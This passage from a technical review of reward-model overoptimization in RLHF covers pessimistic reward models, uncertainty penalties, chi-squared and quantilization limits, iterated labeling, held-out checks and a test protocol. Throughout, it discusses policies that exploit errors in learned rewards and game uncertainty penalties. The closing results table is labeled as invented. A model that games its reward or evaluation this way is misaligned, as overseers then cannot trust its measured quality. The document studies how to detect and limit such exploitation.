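When an overrated output shares its features with a sound training example, these methods push its score down and up at the same time, and the two effects cancel. They therefore also fail under feature collapse.

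COMBO achieved the highest score on 9 of 12 D4RL datasets, and the conservative models of Trabucco and colleagues were optimal on four of seven design tasks. The D4RL scores need the same caution as before, because COMBO lowers learned values directly. Some of its success may therefore come from correcting values at edge-of-reach states rather than from countering errors in the dynamics model.

### The min–max objective

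Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, brought the approach to language models. They start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it against the policy that would exploit it. Write the lead of a policy π for its average reward minus that of a fixed reference policy. The objective is

min over r, max over π: lead of π under r + β · L(r),

where L(r) is the reward model's prediction loss on the preference data. Each training step has three parts:

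- The inner maximum finds the policy that looks best under the current r. Best-of-64 selection does this directly, because no other way of choosing among the same samples gives a higher average r.
- The outer minimum changes r to shrink that policy's lead.
- The loss L(r) stops r from simply giving every new response a low score, because r must still explain the recorded preferences.

The fine-tuned model is thus the least favorable reward model that still fits the data reasonably well. An engineer can then optimize a new policy against it.

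The guarantee for penalized scores needed its bound to hold on every output. The min–max objective avoids this by searching for the policy and the least favorable reward model together. Suppose that training reaches an equilibrium between a policy π̂ and a reward model r̂, where neither can improve its side of the objective. Suppose also that the true reward r* is one of the functions that the network can represent. Since r̂ is the worst case for π̂, replacing it with r* cannot lower the objective. Since π̂ is the best policy under r̂, no rival π has a larger lead under r̂. Together, these give

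true lead of π̂ ≥ lead of π under r̂ − β · (L(r*) − L(r̂)).

If the preference data cover the rival's responses well, r̂ must score them roughly correctly, so π̂ is nearly as good as the rival. The argument evaluates the bound on π̂'s own outputs, where the bound could previously fail.

Xu and colleagues prove a version of this for best-of-N policies, where the shortfall decreases as 1/√M for M preference pairs. But the constants in the bound are large. If rewards lie between −3 and 3, one factor alone is about 445. Even with ordinary coverage (a coefficient of 1) and a very simple class of reward models (a logarithmic term of 10), it would take about 80,000 pairs to bring the bound below 6, the largest possible shortfall.

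The more important condition is that the network can represent r*. This condition replaces the one on u and can fail for similar reasons. If the features do not encode a flaw, no reward model built on them can penalize it, so the worst-case reward over r is still too high.

The experiments used the TL;DR summarization task and models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model, Qwen2.5 32B, compared each summary with one written by a person. The starting policy's summaries won 25.6% of these comparisons. The table shows the results of reinforcement learning.

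| Reward model | Wins with KL penalty | KL divergence | Wins without KL penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a disastrous policy, but the pessimistic one did not. The best-of-64 selection used in fine-tuning has a KL divergence of at most 3.2, and the final policy moved much further than that. The lower scores must therefore have extended to many responses that the fine-tuning never sampled.

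The pessimistic method's gain in quality alone was negligible. It won 40.8%, compared with 40.2% for the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. Its advantage was clearer on a second task, in which models continued movie reviews with the goal of positive sentiment. The same language model labeled the preferences and scored the results, so its score was the true reward by construction. The pessimistic method reached 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty and 95.0% for the next best method. These results come from small models on two narrow tasks, and one of them depends on a single AI judge.

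### A second estimate to check the first

A natural response to errors in u is to train another network to predict them. If u₂ estimates how far u is too low, the score becomes

S₂ = r̂ − λu − λ₂u₂,

and its residual is r̂ − r* − λu − λ₂u₂. The policy can still raise S₂ by finding outputs where this residual is large. The second estimate is another learned proxy, and a third would be too, so adding estimators never removes the problem in principle. The methods that drop u face the same regress, because the pessimistic reward is itself a learned score. Even the settings can depend on learned quantities. COMBO's developers chose theirs without real trials, by looking for the lowest predicted values on rollouts relative to the log.

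In practice, adding another estimator can still help. If each new estimator catches 90% of the confident errors that the others missed, each allows a search ten times as large. But if one output in 2,000 is an error that every estimator would miss, adding more cannot reduce the error rate below that, and best-of-N becomes unsafe at around N = 2,000.

A similar regress arises in image classification. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them correctly, apart from the computation required and a factor of two in distance. Many researchers had hoped that detection would be easier.

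Suppose that a detector labels an ordinary image x correctly, and that for every altered image within distance ε of x it either gives the correct label or rejects the image. One can then build a classifier that never rejects and is correct on every altered image within ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use that label.

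The search always succeeds, because the original x is within ε/2 of the perturbed input and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and every accepted image within that distance gets the correct label. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε.

Such a search would take far too long to run, but it needs no new training data. Tramèr points to evidence that data, more than computing power, limits the robustness of classifiers. A claim of robust detection is therefore about as surprising as a claim of robust classification at half the distance. He checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any known. One detector's claimed accuracy of 75% implied a classifier that was also 75% accurate, while the best existing classifier in that setting reached 30%. These claims arose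 mainly because the researchers had mostly tested their detectors on fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade detection.

### How far the theorem applies to reward models

An uncertainty estimate that rejects overrated outputs resembles a detector, but the theorem does not directly apply to it. The theorem assumes that small changes to an input do not change its correct label. In text, adding the word "not" can reverse an answer's meaning. The policy's outputs are also new texts rather than slightly altered copies of good ones.

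A looser version, derived here and not by Tramèr, shows the difference. Suppose that r̂ is within b of the true reward on every output that u marks as safe, and that changing one word changes the true reward by at most K. We can then score an unsafe output by copying the score of a safe one that differs by h words, with an error of at most b + K · h. If K is small, a reliable uncertainty estimate would also give us a reliable reward model for nearby outputs, which should make us suspicious of the uncertainty estimate. If one word can change the true reward by 5 points, the copied score is nearly useless, so a reliable uncertainty estimate no longer implies a reliable reward model. In that case, it may be easier to know which answers to distrust than to know their true reward.

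False alarms also matter less for a reward model's penalty than in image classification, where rejecting an ordinary image counts as a failure. Best-of-N can choose another answer. If a strict penalty wrongly excluded nine out of ten sound answers at random, drawing ten times as many samples would make up for it. But a real penalty will tend to exclude unusual answers, including the best ones, rather than a random selection. In the extreme case, the policy learns nothing beyond what the starting policy already did.

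The criticism of fixed attacks also applies to Lu and colleagues' replay experiment and Zhang and colleagues' first check of u, because neither used a policy trained to keep u low.

### Outlasting the optimizer

The strongest answer to the regress is that the penalty only has to hold until the engineer stops the optimizer. It does not have to withstand every possible search, because in RLHF the engineer runs the optimizer and decides how long it runs, whereas an attacker on a public image classifier can keep trying.

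Trabucco and colleagues run their final search for 50 steps, the same number as in the training searches, so that it stays in the region where training has lowered the predictions. Performance was fairly stable when they changed the number of steps, but their theory covers only designs close to the data.

Engineers have less control over where the search goes with language models, because reinforcement learning accumulates thousands of updates and can reach outputs that no shorter search would have found. Adversarial training allowed two to three times as many steps, and the pessimistic reward held up at a KL divergence of 114. These are real gains, but neither result gives a safe limit for another task or a larger model. An engineer also has to count all the optimization, not just one run, because applying best-of-N to a trained policy, or reusing the same reward model to train its successor,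 continues the search for the errors that remain.

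## Limiting optimization and checking from outside

Every uncertainty estimate misses some errors in the learned reward, and a long enough search can find them. An engineer can still limit how much optimization increases the frequency of these errors, and can check for them with measurements not used in training.

### The chi-squared penalty

A KL penalty is the usual way to limit optimization, but it barely restrains a policy that makes a few rare outputs much more common. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting policy's outputs is a confident error. Policy P produces such errors 10% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Policy Q only drops the worse half of the starting policy's outputs, which makes the rest twice as likely. The KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.60 for P and 0.69 for Q, so P receives the smaller penalty.

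Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, penalize the chi-squared divergence instead. It depends on the coverage coefficient,

C(π) = E[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], averaged over outputs from π.

A thousandfold increase in this ratio counts as 1,000 in the coefficient but as only 6.9 in the KL divergence, which averages the ratio's logarithm. The coefficient is 1 for the starting policy, about 2 for Q and about 101 for P.

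A small C limits the harm from errors. If Δ is the size of the reward model's error on an output, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average Δ under π ≤ √(C(π) · average Δ² under π₀).

If the only errors are the confident ones, each of size 6, the average of Δ² under the starting policy is 0.0036. The bound is then 0.085 for Q and 0.60 for P, which is almost exactly P's true average error. The uncertainty estimate u does not appear in the inequality, so a mistake in u cannot invalidate it. The bound depends instead on how wrong the reward model is on the starting policy's outputs.

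Huang, Zhan and colleagues build the penalty into direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, by changing one line of code. They prove that the amount of data needed to match a rival policy depends on that rival's C. Methods without such pessimism generally need data that cover every policy the optimizer might choose. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the starting policy generated the responses. If the starting policy almost never writes excellent answers, a rival that does write them has a very large C, so the guarantee is weak.

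### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization, a limit on optimization that ignores the size of the scores. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organization, announced the work. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as a system that ranks the options in a base distribution by expected score and returns a random one from the top fraction q. For a language model, the base distribution is the starting policy.

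No output can then become more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under the starting policy.

If confident errors make up 0.01% of the starting policy's outputs, they make up at most 1% of the quantilizer's outputs when q is 1%. This bound holds however high r̂ is or however low u is on those errors, and for any number of samples. Given 10,000 samples, the quantilizer picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring, whereas best-of-10,000 will usually return a confident error if the samples include one.

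The guarantee is only useful if harmful outputs are rare in the starting policy. *When to use quantilization* justifies a similar assumption by arguing that people writing a reward function may forget some failures but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. This argument is less convincing for a language model. If 5% of the starting policy's answers contain an invented citation and annotators never check citations, a quantilizer with q at 1% could include one in every answer.

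The limit also has to apply to whole answers, because limits on individual steps compound. Quantilizing each of ten successive steps with q at one half could make some answers 1,024 times as likely.

### Inference-time pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the chi-squared penalty when selecting an answer, without any further training. Their method has three steps:

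1. Draw N responses from the starting policy and score them with r̂.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(0, r̂ − t)/β over the responses equals 1, where β sets the strength of the penalty.
3. Go through the responses, accept each with a probability proportional to max(0, r̂ − t), and return the first one accepted.

A response whose score exceeds the threshold by twice as much is twice as likely to be chosen, so one extreme score does not guarantee selection the way it does in best-of-N.

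Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the starting policy's responses to a prompt, and let C* be a rival policy's coverage coefficient. If rewards lie in a known range and N is large enough, the method falls short of the rival by at most a constant times

√(C* · ε²) + β · C* + ε²/β.

With the best β, this is a constant times √(C* · ε²). Huang, Block and colleagues also prove that no method with the same information can get below a quarter of √(C* · ε²) in the worst case.

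The corresponding bound for best-of-N contains the term √(N · ε²), which grows with the number of samples, N. Even with the best possible N, the shortfall can be on the order of ε^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 0.01 when ε is 0.001, ten times the figure for inference-time pessimism.

For a fixed β, the guarantee does not weaken as N increases. Performance that starts above the bound can still decline, but it can't fall below the bound.

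β is hard to choose in practice because its best value depends on ε and C*, which are unknown. Estimating ε needs only labels on ordinary responses, which is easier than checking u on every output. But the sample can miss rare errors. In the example with errors of size 6, a sample of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The engineer would then estimate ε as zero and set β too low.

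Huang, Block and colleagues compared the two methods at N = 8,192, with the small language model Phi-3-Mini as the starting policy. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to that policy.

| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion | +0.9 | −5.6 | +3.4 | +3.3 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +5.6 | +4.1 | +18.4 | +15.4 |
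| Llama, 3 billion | +12.0 | +12.1 | +41.5 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +12.4 | +13.1 | +26.7 | +21.7 |

Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-N made accuracy worse. Many of the other differences could be due to chance, and the researchers used the best β for each comparison. They suspect that the methods perform similarly because answers in these tests are either right or wrong. Their theory predicts that best-of-N does nearly as well as possible in that case.

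Yu and colleagues, who share a co-author with this work, object that the method is too conservative in practice because it treats all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. An uncertainty penalty can be more selective, and an engineer can combine it with the method by replacing r̂ with S in the three steps. The guarantee then applies with ε² as the average squared difference between S and the true reward. A good u reduces ε, and the bound remains valid even with a bad u, though it is looser.

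### Comparing the limits on one example

The worked example from the section on guarantees, with one confident error per 10,000 candidates, shows how much the choice of limit can matter. The next table gives the highest true reward each limit allows when the engineer sets it to the ideal strength. The figures for the chi-squared penalty and quantilization are new calculations.

| Limit | Highest true reward |
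|---|---|
| KL penalty | 1.2 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 2.7 |
| Best-of-N | 2.9 |
| Quantilization | 3.1 |

Quantilization does best because, unlike the KL penalty, it is unaffected by how high the errors score. The ranking could differ for other distributions. Every method fails if the limit is too weak. Quantilization gives a true reward of 2.6 with q at 1% and 3.1 at 0.1%, but zero at 0.01%, where the top fraction contains only errors. Choosing a limit therefore requires some idea of how common confident errors are, but not of which outputs are confident errors.

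### A claim that caution backfires

These limits all keep the policy near its starting point, so it matters whether some starting points are easier to exploit. *Pessimism's Paradox* claims that more conservative ones are. The study used DPO to prepare three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, with weak, medium and strong penalties for departing from the original. It then trained each version by reinforcement learning against the average score of three reward models.

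They measured damage by the gap between the reward models' score and accuracy on GSM8K, each divided by its starting value. The positive gaps over training added up to 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

Three settings are too few to establish a trend, since three unrelated numbers will be in increasing order one time in six. The paper's claim of statistical significance is therefore not credible. The same coefficient also set the strength of the KL penalty during reinforcement learning, so the runs differed in more than their starting policies.

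The gap is hard to interpret. A positive gap means that the reward models' score grew more than accuracy did. The measured gap was mostly negative, yet the paper takes this as evidence that the reward models overestimated performance. For the least conservative version, the gap reached −3 million, likely because accuracy was zero in the first measurement and the calculation divided by a tiny constant instead. Any later correct answer would then make the gap hugely negative, and the total, which counts only positive gaps, would miss most of the damage in that run.

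The proposed mechanism has little support either. The paper argues that conservative training lowers the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, and that lower entropy speeds up exploitation. But the three entropies were nearly equal, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the proof in the appendix shows that entropy rises with conservatism. The experiment gives little reason to prefer a less cautious starting policy.

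### New labels on the policy's outputs

Limiting optimization makes the policy less likely to find errors in the learned reward but doesn't remove them. Correcting them requires new information, most directly from new judgments of the policy's current outputs.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model marked the better one. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimized a policy against it. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. Most results average eight runs.

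In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence. The gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

Training on the labels from all four rounds worked best. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse, with no more data than in the first round, so the benefit came partly from which outputs were labeled and not just from the number of labels.

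The starting point of each round also mattered, and restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy and drew the same total number of labels from all rounds, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, because a policy that has narrowed to a few bad behaviors rarely samples better ones.

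In every round, the distribution of the reward model's scores diverged again from that of the gold model's scores once the policy had moved far enough from the labeled outputs. New labels therefore extend the range of safe optimization, but labeling has to continue as the policy moves. Human labels might help less than the gold model's did, because people who overlook invented citations in the first round may overlook them in the fourth.

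### Choosing which outputs to label

A common way to save labels is to collect them where u is highest. This can find errors on which ensemble members disagree, but it misses errors on which they agree, where u is low. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random, and estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to error.

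Some labels therefore have to go to outputs with a high S and a low u, which a penalized policy learns to produce. If 2% of these outputs are confident errors, labeling 150 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Labeling only the most uncertain tenth of outputs would never find one. A few labels on high-u outputs are still useful for checking whether the penalty is excluding good answers. A random sample of all outputs gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate.

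How the engineer pairs the outputs also matters. If the policy now pads every answer, reviewers who compare two of its answers can reveal little about their view of padding, because both answers contain it. Pairing a current answer with one from the starting policy lets them reject the padding. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, both answers in each comparison came from the same policy, so mixed pairs might have worked better.

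### Checks kept out of training

Scores from an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share, so at least one measure of quality must come from outside it. The main options are human audits, checkable answers, and reward models trained on different data and built from a different model family. But auditors may overlook a plausible falsehood. A correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and most requests have no checkable answer. Another reward model may share the original's biases, as T5-XXL may have done in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Afrin and Shihab therefore consider two outside measures most credible when they work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge.

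A check stays independent only as long as nobody optimizes against it. Even if its scores are kept out of the training reward, engineers optimize against it when they use it to choose among checkpoints, the saved versions of a policy from different stages of training. This is a form of best-of-N with whole policies as the candidates.

Suppose 20 checkpoints each give acceptable answers half the time, and reviewers audit 100 answers from each. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the highest-scoring of the 20 will appear about 9 points better than it is. With 400 checkpoints from runs at many settings, the overestimate grows to about 15 points.

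A fresh audit of the chosen checkpoint removes this illusion but not a bias in the check. If reviewers prefer padded answers, selecting by their ratings favors the checkpoint with the most padding, and the same reviewers will approve of it again in the audit.

It is therefore safer to use one check to choose the checkpoint and a different kind of check for the final decision. The training team shouldn't see the final check's prompts or scores until it has made its choice. If the policy fails and the team changes the training and tries again, the final check has also become part of the selection, so the next attempt needs new prompts and, if possible, new reviewers.

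### A test protocol

An engineer can combine these measures to test whether a policy exploits its uncertainty penalty:

1. Choose several values of λ, including zero, and several strengths of the KL penalty. Set aside the final check before training begins.
2. Train a policy at each combination, always from the same starting policy, until S stops rising. Repeat each run with at least one other random seed.
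3. At fixed values of the KL divergence, sample the policy's outputs and record r̂, u and S for each one.
4. Pair each output with a reference output, meaning the starting policy's answer to the same prompt. Ask reviewers which is better, without telling them which policy wrote which.
5. Group the outputs by u and by their lead in r̂ over the reference output, and compare the predicted and actual win rates in each group.
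6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with pairs of reference outputs, to measure the reward model's normal error in each group.

The Bradley–Terry model supplies the predicted win rates, so reviewers don't have to score quality. If outputs with a 2-point lead win 55% of the time instead of the predicted 88%, their real lead is about 0.2 points, and r̂ overestimates it by 1.8. Judging 400 pairs from a group gives its win rate to within about 5 percentage points.

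The results below are invented. They cover only outputs with a low u and a lead of about 2 points.

| Source of the outputs | Predicted wins | Actual wins | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 88% | 86% | 0.2 |
| Policy trained with λ = 0 | 88% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Policy trained with λ = 1 | 88% | 55% | 1.8 |

All three groups have the same u, so their errors would be similar if u were accurate. The rise from 0.2 to 0.6 comes from ordinary exploitation of the reward model, because that policy had no reason to lower u. The further rise to 1.8 appears only when the policy gains from a low u, as second-order Goodharting predicts. The two trained policies should be at a similar KL divergence, since otherwise the difference might only reflect how far each has moved.

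If quality falls while u rises, the engineer can increase λ. If quality falls while u stays low, the engineer should send the overrated outputs to reviewers for labeling. Until the reward model has been retrained on those labels, a reasonable limit on optimization is the largest KL divergence at which the policy's outputs are no more overrated than the starting policy's outputs with the same u.
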